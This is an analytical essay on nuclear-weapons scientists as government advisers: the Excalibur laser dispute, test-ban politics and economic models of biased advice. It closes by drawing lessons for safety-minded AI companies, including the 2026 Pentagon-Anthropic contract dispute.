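In an X-ray laser, thin metal rods surround a nuclear bomb. The bomb's X-rays turn each rod into a hot gas, which emits a burst of X-rays along the rod's length just before the explosion destroys the device. In principle, each rod could be aimed at a different missile.

The beam must be very narrow to do damage at a distance. A beam that spreads by one part in 100,000 is ten metres wide after 1,000 kilometres. Halving the spread puts the same energy on a quarter of the area, so each square metre receives four times as much. Livermore's first design, Excalibur, had a set goal for brightness, the power sent into a given angle. In 1984 the laboratory's theorists proposed Super-Excalibur, which was meant to be much brighter because it would direct its beams more precisely.

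Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the laser work, thought Teller was misleading the government about it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined his complaint in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). On 22 December 1983, after a successful underground test, Teller wrote to Keyworth that the results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Within a week Woodruff had drafted a correction, in which he called the agreement only qualitative and wrote that many physics questions remained. Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that he not send it, reasoning that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

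A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the senior arms control negotiator, and to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He told Nitze that a single laser "the size of an executive desk" might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Nobody had yet carried out a nuclear test of Super-Excalibur. Woodruff drafted another letter, in which he called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely" and wrote that even Excalibur would need about $150 million a year for several years. Batzel again preferred that he not send it, this time because he did not want Woodruff discussing budgets with Nitze.

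Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours but left nothing in writing. He never gave his view to McFarlane or to William Casey, the director of the CIA. Teller's younger colleague Lowell Wood had briefed Casey in April 1985, using figures that came partly from test results Livermore corrected that summer. Woodruff resigned his post in October. In April 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory, alleging that Batzel had retaliated against him. The university upheld much of the complaint, and Woodruff later took charge of Livermore's work on treaty verification.

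The GAO reported that Livermore's official statements, including Woodruff's own, resembled most of those he objected to. Three weeks after Teller's letter to Keyworth, for example, Woodruff had reported "excellent quantitative agreement" on two of the three measurements. Livermore scientists who knew the programme disagreed about whether Teller's and Wood's statements were accurate. John Foster, who had directed Livermore in the 1960s and testified with Teller against the 1963 treaty, investigated for the Energy Department, and the officials who had received the claims told him they had not felt misled.

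These findings do not clear Teller. The GAO tested only whether the two channels had said similar things, using Livermore's official statements as its standard, and did not try to judge which claims were correct. Nor did it search the official record for anything like the desk-sized weapon, the most extravagant claim. Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported that claim, and GAO (1986) described the laser as a research programme with many unresolved issues. Teller did use qualifications such as "in principle", but a busy official would probably have remembered the desk-sized weapon rather than the qualifications. In 1989 Representative Pete Stark called the 1988 audit "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and demanded a retraction, which the GAO refused, as The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reported.

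Batzel's decisions left a lopsided written record. Teller, who had no responsibility for the programme, could write to the president's closest advisers, while Woodruff, who ran it, could correct him only in person. George Dacey, a former head of the Sandia laboratory who also investigated, thought Batzel had acted within his authority but conceded that including Woodruff's views would have made the record more complete. The government gave up the X-ray laser in the early 1990s without having built a weapon.

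### Stockpile stewardship and the Senate

Congress ended American nuclear testing before the laboratories had agreed to stop. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, it passed an amendment sponsored by Senator Mark Hatfield and others that halted tests for nine months. The amendment then allowed up to 15 tests before a permanent stop in 1996, unless another country tested. It also required the president to plan for a worldwide ban by 30 September 1996. The last American test took place on 23 September 1992. President Clinton extended the halt and conducted none of the 15 permitted tests.

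Clinton then faced the objection that had worn Carter down. His administration offered the laboratories stockpile stewardship, a programme to keep old warheads working without exploding them. Engineers take some warheads apart each year to look for signs of ageing. Designers simulate explosions on supercomputers and check parts of the calculation by experiment. In a subcritical experiment, for example, they compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Livermore also got a giant laser that compresses fusion fuel. The government planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the programme.

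The directors accepted a ban on these terms. In August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty that allowed no nuclear yield at all. The directors would have to report each year whether the warheads were still safe and reliable. If they lost confidence in a vital weapon, Clinton said, he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty. The directors thus gained, along with the money, a more formal say over testing than Agnew and Batzel had had. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, discusses how the test ban debate affected his duties.

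Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Burr describes the laboratories' support as lukewarm at best. The directors testified that they expected stewardship to work but could not guarantee it. Their testimony was honest, but it gave doubtful senators a reason to vote no. Conservative Republicans under Jesse Helms had also forced the vote before the administration had made a serious case for the treaty. It fell 19 votes short of the required two-thirds, so stronger support from the directors would probably not have saved it.

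In 1963 the Joint Chiefs' safeguards had helped to win approval for a treaty and to protect the laboratories' budgets. In 1999 the comprehensive test ban treaty failed, but the laboratories kept the programme. The government also kept its halt on testing, and the case for the halt grew stronger over time. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, later concluded that the warheads could last for decades with proper care.

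### Trump's instruction

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and constantly does so without nuclear explosions. Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others missile tests. The vice president and the secretary of defense did not clarify which he meant. A few days later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said that the tests then planned would not involve nuclear explosions.

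Little is publicly known about the laboratories' advice. Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that runs them, had told senators that spring that he would not recommend explosive tests. Independent experts firmly opposed them. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) reported that they agreed other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. Isidor Rabi had told Eisenhower much the same in 1957, and the argument is stronger now because the United States has records of more than 1,000 tests and thirty years of stewardship. Supporters of testing reply that simulations can't fully replace explosions, and that Russia and China may already be conducting small secret tests.

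As far as is publicly known, the United States had not resumed nuclear explosive testing by early December 2026. On 30 September NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026) linked the experiment to allegations that China muffles secret tests, using the method Albert Latter worked out in 1959 while arguing against a ban. The following week *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) reported that the administration was pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites.

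## Does government patronage select advisers who agree with it?

American scientists who wanted more weapons often gained laboratories and official posts, while several who wanted fewer lost theirs. The simplest explanation is that officials favoured people who agreed with them. Three other processes could produce much the same pattern, and they differ in how much an adviser can hope to change officials' views.

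### Four explanations

Officials may appoint, fund and consult people who already share their aims. Scientists may also select themselves, since those who dislike weapons work tend not to apply for it. But agreement can arise without selection. Advisers may adapt their advice to keep their access to officials, or they may persuade officials to want weapons they had not thought of. Rival agencies may also each sponsor experts who support their own position, so that advisers agree with their sponsors but disagree with advisers elsewhere in the government.

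| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Advisers held their views before they were appointed, and officials passed over equally able people who disagreed | Officials often appoint and keep people who disagree with them |
| Adaptation | A scientist's advice changes on gaining or losing access, or differs in private | The advice is the same in and out of office |
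| Persuasion | Officials change their aims after hearing the scientist, while officials who did not hear it do not | Officials wanted the weapon already |
| Rival sponsors | Agencies that disagree employ experts who disagree, at the same time | Experts oppose their own sponsors as often as they oppose other agencies |

Selection, persuasion and adaptation each fit part of the record. Edward Teller argued for the hydrogen bomb in 1945, years before the Air Force began supporting him, so he did not adopt that view to please it. John von Neumann convinced Bernard Schriever, who later ran the missile programme, that a light hydrogen bomb was coming, which looks like persuasion. Herbert York turned against the arms race after he left Livermore, which is consistent with adaptation, though he may have learned more by then. Isidor Rabi remained chairman of the GAC after testifying for Oppenheimer,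 so selection cannot have been strict.

Persuasion can also lead to selection. After scientists had persuaded the government to open Livermore, the laboratory needed people who were willing to design new weapons. Anyone looking only at its later hiring would see only the selection. The order of events is therefore the best evidence, but the record of it is often incomplete because officials seldom noted whom they had considered and rejected.

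### Sixty years of argument

In *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962), an early and influential account, the political scientist Robert Gilpin traced many of the scientists' technical disputes to different political assumptions about the Soviet Union and the arms race. He divided the advisers into those who wanted above all to control the arms race, those who wanted to contain the Soviet Union by limited means, and those who wanted to contain it without such limits. If he was right, an official who chose between two experts was also choosing between two political outlooks.

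Herman Wolk, an Air Force historian writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine that October, saw the same thing in the test ban debate. Scientists agreed that a large cavity could muffle an underground explosion. Hans Bethe still favoured a treaty because he thought the Soviet negotiators were sincere, while Teller opposed one because he did not trust them. Wolk pointed out that the Soviet Union resumed testing about a year after Bethe published this view. But this did not test Bethe's prediction that the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty intending to cheat, because it had signed no treaty and it announced the tests.

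Gilpin's groups are less useful for predicting a particular scientist's advice. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence all changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb between the war and 1949, so an official who picked one of them for his views might soon have received different advice from what he expected.

Solly Zuckerman put more of the responsibility on the laboratories. He was a zoologist who became chief scientific adviser to Britain's defence ministry in 1960 and later to the whole government. In *Nuclear Illusion and Reality* (1982), he argued that a new warhead usually begins with a technician who sees how to improve an old one, and that the armed services find a military need for it afterwards. Livermore's search for customers in 1953 fits this account, but Norris Bradbury's 1958 complaint that the services now dictated designs to Los Alamos does not. Zuckerman knew the process well,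 but he had also served the ministers who approved the weapons, which gave him some reason to blame the technicians.

Historians then asked how military money had affected physics. Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020) cites the historian Paul Forman's figures that the military supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. These figures must include funding from the civilian AEC, since it dominated the funding of high-energy physics by the mid-1950s. Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* summarises the dispute that followed. Forman argued in 1987 that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy" and that the country used them far more than they used it. Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that military work had broadened physics, and that most physicists welcomed the change and were not unhappy to contribute to national security.

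Stuart Leslie's 1993 book on MIT and Stanford supported Forman. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) quotes Leslie's judgement that in many disciplines "the military set the paradigm for postwar American science". The *Isis* article *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) countered that physicists who built military devices were also working on fundamental problems. Physics Today reports that half of the Office of Naval Research's funding went to nonmilitary research. But it also reports Benjamin Wilson's finding that the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to the field of nonlinear optics.

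Forman and Kevles were partly answering different questions. A physicist could welcome military money, as Kevles said, and still work on problems the military had made attractive, as Forman said. The physicist would not have to adapt consciously or give up any opinion.

Wang's own example shows how much freedom rival sponsors gave scientists. In April 1957 Stanford University asked the AEC, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation for a two-mile electron accelerator, which would cost $78 million to build and $14 million a year to run. The Stanford physicists privately preferred the Navy's research office because it interfered less. PSAC proposed that the three agencies share the cost, but the AEC refused and offered to pay the full cost itself. In May 1959 Eisenhower announced that he would ask Congress for $100 million.

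Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the two physicists behind the proposal, was by then a PSAC consultant. In 1961 he led the panel that undercut the AEC's case for atmospheric tests. A scientist could therefore ask the AEC for a very large machine and still give it unwelcome advice. Forman could reply that every possible sponsor used the Cold War to justify its spending. The AEC defended even an accelerator with no obvious military use by telling Congress that the United States had to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

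Wilson (2025) applies a similar argument to the advisers known for restraint. *Strange Stability* examines the theory that nuclear weapons are safest when neither side could gain by striking first, even in a crisis, which favours missiles in submarines and hardened silos. In an interview about the book, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (Harvard Gazette, 2025), he says that strategists wanted to protect these weapons before they had the theory, and often used it to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. The advisers had close ties to weapons contractors and military institutions. In his account, they always asked for more research and development, and dismissed disarmament as dangerous and impossible to verify.

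Some of his evidence concerns money. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), an essay that reads the book mainly for its lessons about AI policy, recounts how Bethe and Richard Garwin's 1968 *Scientific American* article on missile defence began as a draft supporting the weapon, which the magazine's editors helped turn into a case against it. Both physicists also had contracts with weapons makers, unknown to later activists who admired their independence.

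The contracts are a good reason to distrust the men's reputation for independence, but they do not show that money changed the advice. The published article opposed a weapon that contractors wanted to build. Wilson's "always" is also too strong. In 1958, PSAC recommended ending nuclear tests, which were the central part of warhead research. Wilson could fairly reply that the same committee wanted missile tests to continue.

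His point about disarmament is harder to settle. The case against disarmament suited the laboratories, but it could still have been correct. Khrushchev refused foreign inspectors on Soviet territory in 1963, so American advisers had good reason to doubt that anyone could verify disarmament.

### Why an honest leader might prefer agreement

Economists have shown that a leader who wants only the truth may do best with like-minded advisers. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser who knows something the leader does not sends a message, and the leader then decides. The message takes no effort to send, and the leader cannot check it.

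Suppose the right number of missiles from the president's point of view is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000. The adviser knows the number but always wants 50 more. If the president took the adviser's figure at face value, the adviser would add 50. If the president subtracted 50 to correct for this, the adviser would add 100, so the president can't believe any exact figure.

The adviser can still honestly report a rough range. If each wants the decision as close as possible to their own ideal, the most informative arrangement has three ranges: below 133, from 133 to 467, and above 467. The president picks the middle of the range the adviser names, about 67, 300 or 733. When the right number is exactly 133, the adviser wants 183, which is equally far from 67 and 300, so the adviser gains nothing by naming the wrong range.

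An adviser who wants 100 extra missiles can convey only whether the number is above or below 300, and one who wants 250 extra can convey nothing. In general, if the bias is a fraction *b* of the whole scale, the number of usable ranges is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. A government with no wish for flattery can therefore still select advisers who share its aims, because they can give it more precise advice.

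The adviser who shares the leader's aims may know less. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a more biased expert, or both. In the model, the truth lies between 0 and 1, and each person sees one yes-or-no clue. If the leader has only her own clue and the expert's, the expert's report moves her estimate by 0.25. A biased expert will lie if this brings the decision closer to what he wants, which happens when his bias exceeds half that amount, or 0.125.

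If another adviser of almost equal accuracy also reports honestly, the expert's report moves the estimate by only about a fifth, and the largest bias at which the expert stays honest falls to about 0.10. An expert with a bias of 0.11 would therefore be honest alone but not alongside the other adviser, so the leader may do better to drop the loyal adviser and keep the expert. If the expert's bias grows much larger, she should drop the expert instead. This is one possible reason why a new president with very different aims might dismiss able advisers whom the previous president had trusted.

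### When a biased adviser is worth more

A leader can also learn from an adviser's known bias. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational leader should sometimes seek out biased advice, even when neutral advice is just as easy to get. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and stressed the value of an unexpected recommendation.

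A president might think a test ban is as likely to be good as bad. A hawkish adviser would endorse the ban 30% of the time if it is good and 5% if it is bad, while a dovish adviser would endorse it 95% of the time if it is good and 70% if it is bad. The hawk's endorsement is six times as likely if the ban is good (30 divided by 5), so it moves the president from even odds to six to one, or about an 86% chance that the ban is good. The dove's endorsement is only 1.36 times as likely.

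| Advice | Chance if the ban is good | Chance if the ban is bad | President's new belief that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk endorses | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Hawk opposes | 70% | 95% | 42% |
| Dove endorses | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| Dove opposes | 5% | 30% | 14% |

Either adviser tells the president much more by going against type, but each does so only 17.5% of the time.

Calvert's model shows why a president who favors the ban can gain more from consulting a like-minded dove than an opposing hawk. Suppose the president thinks there is a 70% chance that the ban is good and will go ahead if the chance is above 50%. The hawk's advice makes no difference, because the president's estimate falls only to 63% if the hawk objects and rises to 93% if the hawk agrees. If the dove objects, the estimate falls to 28% and the president stops.

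In 1958 Eisenhower already leaned towards a nuclear test halt, so he would have learned more if the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) had found a fatal flaw in the idea than he did when Lewis Strauss objected again. An outsider who saw him consulting scientists who favoured a halt could easily have thought he chose them for agreeing with him, even though he had good reason to consult them.

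The calculation assumes that the president knows each adviser's bias and that the advice is sincere. The Joint Chiefs' support for the 1963 treaty looked like a hawk's endorsement and probably carried more weight in the Senate than Jerome Wiesner's. But the Chiefs had obtained their four safeguards in return, so their support was weaker evidence of the treaty's merits.

Canice Prendergast examined insincere agreement in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). He considered a manager who can judge a worker's report only by comparing it with the manager's own impression. The worker then benefits from guessing that impression and reporting something close to it. Stronger rewards make the worker try harder but also make the report less honest. The hawk in the example might want to please a president who favours the ban, and so endorse it 60% of the time when it is good and 50% of the time when it is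 bad. The endorsement would then raise the president's belief that the ban is good only from 50% to about 55%.

Prendergast wrote about firms, but secrecy made the problem worse in nuclear policy because few people could check an adviser's work. The problem was less serious for bomb designs, since a failed test was hard to hide from officials. There was no similar test of whether a larger arsenal would deter the Soviet Union, so an adviser who echoed the president on that question ran little risk of being proved wrong.

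### What the meeting records show

Political scientists have begun to test these ideas on large numbers of advisers. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues collected records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They divided the records into 104,504 remarks by 1,134 people and identified 950 decisions about adversaries, classing 702 as conflictual and 248 as cooperative. Eisenhower's administration made 417 of the decisions.

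The researchers could not ask most of these people how hawkish they were, so they estimated it using Cold War surveys of American foreign policy leaders. The surveys included 15 questions on matters such as using force to contain communism. The researchers trained a computer model to predict the answers from sex, decade of birth, education, party, and military or diplomatic experience, then used it to estimate a score for everyone in the meetings.

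Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend conflict than those at the 20th. The mix of advisers also predicted presidents' decisions. Moving from the least hawkish set of speakers to the most hawkish raised the expected number of conflictual decisions per meeting from 0.14 to 0.42. The same change in the president's own score raised it only from 0.26 to 0.28, although eight presidents are too few to prove that a president's views hardly matter.

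The study also found little sign that presidents surrounded themselves with like-minded advisers. Differences between administrations accounted for only 4% to 18% of the variation in hawkishness, and the rest was within administrations. In a sample of 258 meetings, presidents asked for information or advice in about a third of their remarks, and 64% of the meetings included some disagreement.

This is good evidence against a strong selection effect at the top of government, but weaker evidence about scientists. Bethe and Teller were both civilian physicists with doctorates, born in the same decade, so the model would give them nearly the same score unless their parties differed. The study would not detect a president who chose only physicists who agreed with him about testing. The records also start once an adviser has reached the president, so they leave out choices made lower down, such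 as whom the Air Force put on its boards or whom Livermore hired.

Hawkish speakers might also be linked to conflictual decisions because a president who already meant to act invited more hawks or let them talk longer. Jost and colleagues controlled for the subject of each meeting. They also ran a test that did not use the meetings, comparing the most senior advisers' hawkishness scores with the number of military disputes in each of 501 months. Months with more hawkish advisers still had more disputes. This makes manipulated invitations a less likely explanation, though the advisers were not randomly assigned.

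Hawks may also have an advantage after they are appointed. *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Schub 2023) describes related work on whose recommendations prevailed. Hawkish advisers had more influence because others deferred to them. Advisers who prepared harder also had more influence, but the two groups were mostly different people. Experience and social connections made no difference. If this holds for scientists, weapons advocates could have won more arguments even under a president who chose advisers fairly.

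Elizabeth Saunders (2017) puts more weight on the leader, arguing in *No Substitute for Experience* that presidents who know foreign policy can keep expert advisers' biases in check, while inexperienced presidents delegate so much that those biases grow. For example, Eisenhower, who knew foreign policy well, questioned Strauss's case for very large bombs. But Jost and colleagues tested for this pattern in their data and found that hawkish advisers mattered no less under experienced presidents.

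*Leaders, Advisers, and the Political Origins of Elite Support for War* (Saunders 2018) combines a survey experiment with a study of the 2009 decision to send more troops to Afghanistan. Saunders concludes that presidents bargain with the advisers whose public support or opposition would most affect opinion. Kennedy's concessions to the Joint Chiefs in 1963 fit this conclusion well.

Presidents may want advisers who are more hawkish than they are. Malis (2024), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, models a leader who wants to deter enemies, get accurate advice and win re-election. In the model, a hawkish adviser makes threats to retaliate more believable, so leaders of either party may choose one, while neither gains from choosing a dovish one. In data on 58 countries from 1963 to 2021, leaders from dovish parties were more than twice as likely as those from hawkish parties to appoint defence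 and foreign ministers from outside their own party. This evidence is descriptive and does not cover scientists, but it suggests that hawks could prosper under a leader who did not share their views.

Nobody has studied selection itself nearly as well. *Elites in the Making and Breaking of Foreign Policy* (Saunders 2022) calls the choice of foreign policy officials below the head of government "mostly unexplored".

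### Pressure and self-selection today

Surveys of living experts can measure adaptation more directly, because researchers can ask the same questions in public and in private. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 American foreign policy professionals, mostly at think tanks, about China and asked a random half to give their names first. If people adapt to please their colleagues or future employers, the named half should give more hawkish answers.

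On average, respondents did not sound more hawkish when they had given their names. But the 21.8% who said that they or their colleagues had felt pressure to express certain views on China, usually hawkish ones, did sound more hawkish when named. In 55 interviews, many people described framing their real recommendations in terms of threats to make them more persuasive. PSAC's military case for a test halt in 1958 sounds similar, though it was probably sincere.

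Two problems weaken the result for the pressured group. The researchers asked about pressure at the end of the survey, so having to give a name may have affected who reported it. Only 6.3% of the people they contacted completed the survey, and those who felt most vulnerable may have chosen not to take part. At most, the study suggests that a minority noticeably change what they say when they have to give their names, and that the rest say much the same either way.

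*What Do Think Tanks Think?* found more support for selection. Think tank experts were more hawkish than professors, and those who worked nearer to Capitol Hill were more hawkish still. Professors who had worked for the federal government were also more hawkish than other professors. Self-selection, in which people who favour intervention seek jobs close to power, explained more of this than differences in expertise did. These people may seek such jobs because they expect powerful institutions to hire hawks. Something similar probably happened in nuclear weapons work, since many scientists left Los Alamos after 1945 and those who objected most to weapons had the least reason to return.

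### The trouble with famous careers

Most arguments about scientists and patronage rest on a few famous people, whom historians chose because of what happened to them. If 90 scientists advocate weapons and 30 favour restraint, and each has a one in ten chance of high office, about nine advocates and three supporters of restraint will reach it. Advocates will hold three times as many posts even though officials treated both groups alike.

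Advocates who gained little influence are easy to forget. Wendell Latimer, who urged Lawrence to take up the hydrogen bomb, plays little part in the later history, and nobody cites him as proof that advocacy failed to bring influence. Scientists who favored restraint and left government work in 1945 are also overlooked, though they might have gained influence had they stayed.

The famous careers were also connected. Lawrence, Teller and York, for example, all gained from the same campaign for Livermore. Because their successes depended on the same sponsors, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

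Even the classification of scientists as advocates of weapons or of restraint depends on which year's advice a historian uses. George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner both sat on von Neumann's missile committee in 1954. Going by their advice that year, a historian would count both as weapons advocates who rose to become presidential science advisers, but would count them as proof that scientists who favored restraint could still hold office if going by their advice in 1960.

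A fairer test would compare what every member of the GAC, PSAC and the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board had said about weapons before being appointed with what similar scientists had said before officials considered them and passed them over. Even this test could detect only a large bias. If advocates had a 20% chance of promotion and other scientists 10%, a researcher would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. These committees probably had too few members with clear views on record for this.

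## What the precedent says about safety-minded AI companies

Some companies say that a main reason they build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, is to reduce the dangers of AI. One of their arguments is that governments will listen only to companies at the frontier. Teller and Lawrence got officials to listen in much the same way, by offering them something they wanted, and several writers on AI have used the nuclear record to judge whether this strategy can work. Since 2025, the companies' own dealings with the US government have tested it more directly.

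### The argument in steps

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a version of the argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company reasons, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier, and commercial success gives them more influence over policy and industry norms. The part about policy has six steps:

1. Other companies or countries will build very powerful AI whether or not this company does.
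2. By building it too, the company learns things that officials need to know and makes something they want to use.
3. Officials therefore consult the company.
4. The company keeps its original aims while it competes for customers and investors.
5. Officials sometimes follow its advice when they would otherwise have done something more dangerous.
6. The good this does outweighs the harm of adding another strong competitor to the race.

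Meetings and contracts show that officials consult a company, but the argument depends on whether the company changes their decisions. Suppose that winning one important decision would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, while the company's work adds 0.3 points by making its rivals hurry. The company then has to raise its side's chance of winning that decision by more than 15 percentage points to do more good than harm. Other reasons to build, such as doing safety research on the strongest models, could justify the work even if nobody in government listened.

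### What writers on AI take from the nuclear record

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from their case study of the atomic scientists that prestige, expertise and access are not enough to affect decisions reliably, and that to do so "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviewed the study for readers concerned about AI. One of its cases is the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who in 1944 urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project. Churchill was hostile and Roosevelt seemed to agree with Bohr, but soon afterwards the two leaders decided to keep the project secret and put Bohr under surveillance.

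Their other main case is Leo Szilard. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) recounts that after Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, the administration set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, who had spent 40 years in the federal research bureaucracy. One of its military members objected that a new weapon needed at least two wars to prove its worth, and that morale mattered more. The committee authorised $6,000 for research and took months to pay it. Szilard had been right about the physics. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of an AI research institute's study of him, credits him with predicting that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones.

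Langosco accepts that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they work with, but is not fully convinced that only decision-makers have reliable influence. That doubt seems right. Szilard and Bohr were asking governments at war to give up an advantage, which is about the hardest request an adviser can make. James Killian was not the decision-maker in 1958, yet he helped Eisenhower towards a test halt. The claim that only decision-makers have reliable influence gives AI companies some encouragement, because a chief executive decides what the company trains and releases, but it gives them much less reason to expect to steer a government.

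Other writers on AI risk worry more about mistaken races. Germany decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, but the Manhattan Project's scientists kept working to build a bomb before Germany did. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and almost nobody followed him. Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND in the late 1950s and worked up to seventy hours a week on the threat of a Soviet missile attack. In 1961 he learned that American intelligence could find only four Soviet ICBMs, when the United States had about forty. These writers fear that the people who care most about AI's dangers will likewise hasten them by racing against a rival who isn't competing. Secret information may make the mistake worse, since those who have it tend to trust it.

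This is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing in a foreign crash programme. It is a weaker objection to the race between companies, because companies can try each other's models. Governments have also underestimated their rivals, as when the United States expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came.

Matias draws a more suspicious lesson from Benjamin Wilson's history of the arms control advisers. Wilson describes a doctrine of "development without deployment", which let experts oppose deploying a weapon while being paid to work on it. Matias thinks AI insiders could use "safety" and "alignment" as the nuclear advisers used "stability", defining the words to suit their employers. Matias would prefer to pay people in government, universities and auditing firms to test AI independently, and admits that this is also an argument about who gets money. The suspicion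 is most useful when a company recommends more of the research it sells, and less useful for explaining why a company would turn down a customer.

### Who got defence work

Companies whose leaders had supported limits on AI could evidently still get defence work. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Musk had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the Senate that year that a federal agency should license them.

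But the companies had already relaxed their own limits on military work. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic wrote looser terms for defence users than for ordinary customers. The companies may have changed their minds about what the country needed, or they may have wanted the contracts, and the timing is consistent with both.

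The Trump administration tended to appoint people who wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI. Sankar had campaigned for the Pentagon to buy more commercial technology. President Trump chose David Sacks, an investor who opposed heavy regulation, as his adviser on AI. Under President Biden, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sat on a Homeland Security board on AI safety, but the Trump administration dismissed the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

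### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means to enforce these terms and could not see what military users asked Claude to do.

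In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The commentator thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called the clause "highly unusual language". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. In January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

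Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

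Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case for changing suppliers. Its research chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had proposed that commanders call the company during an operation to ask for an exception to its terms, which a commander would not want to do. But Hegseth could simply have ended the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on new contract language. He is unlikely to have written that if he believed Anthropic might sabotage military systems, so the designation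 looks like an attempt to pressure or punish the company.

The Pentagon quickly found replacements for Anthropic's models. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, 90% of the classified AI work had left Anthropic by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest was due to follow by October.

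### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day Trump banned Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two were almost the same as Anthropic's. But OpenAI also agreed that the Pentagon could use its models "for all lawful purposes".

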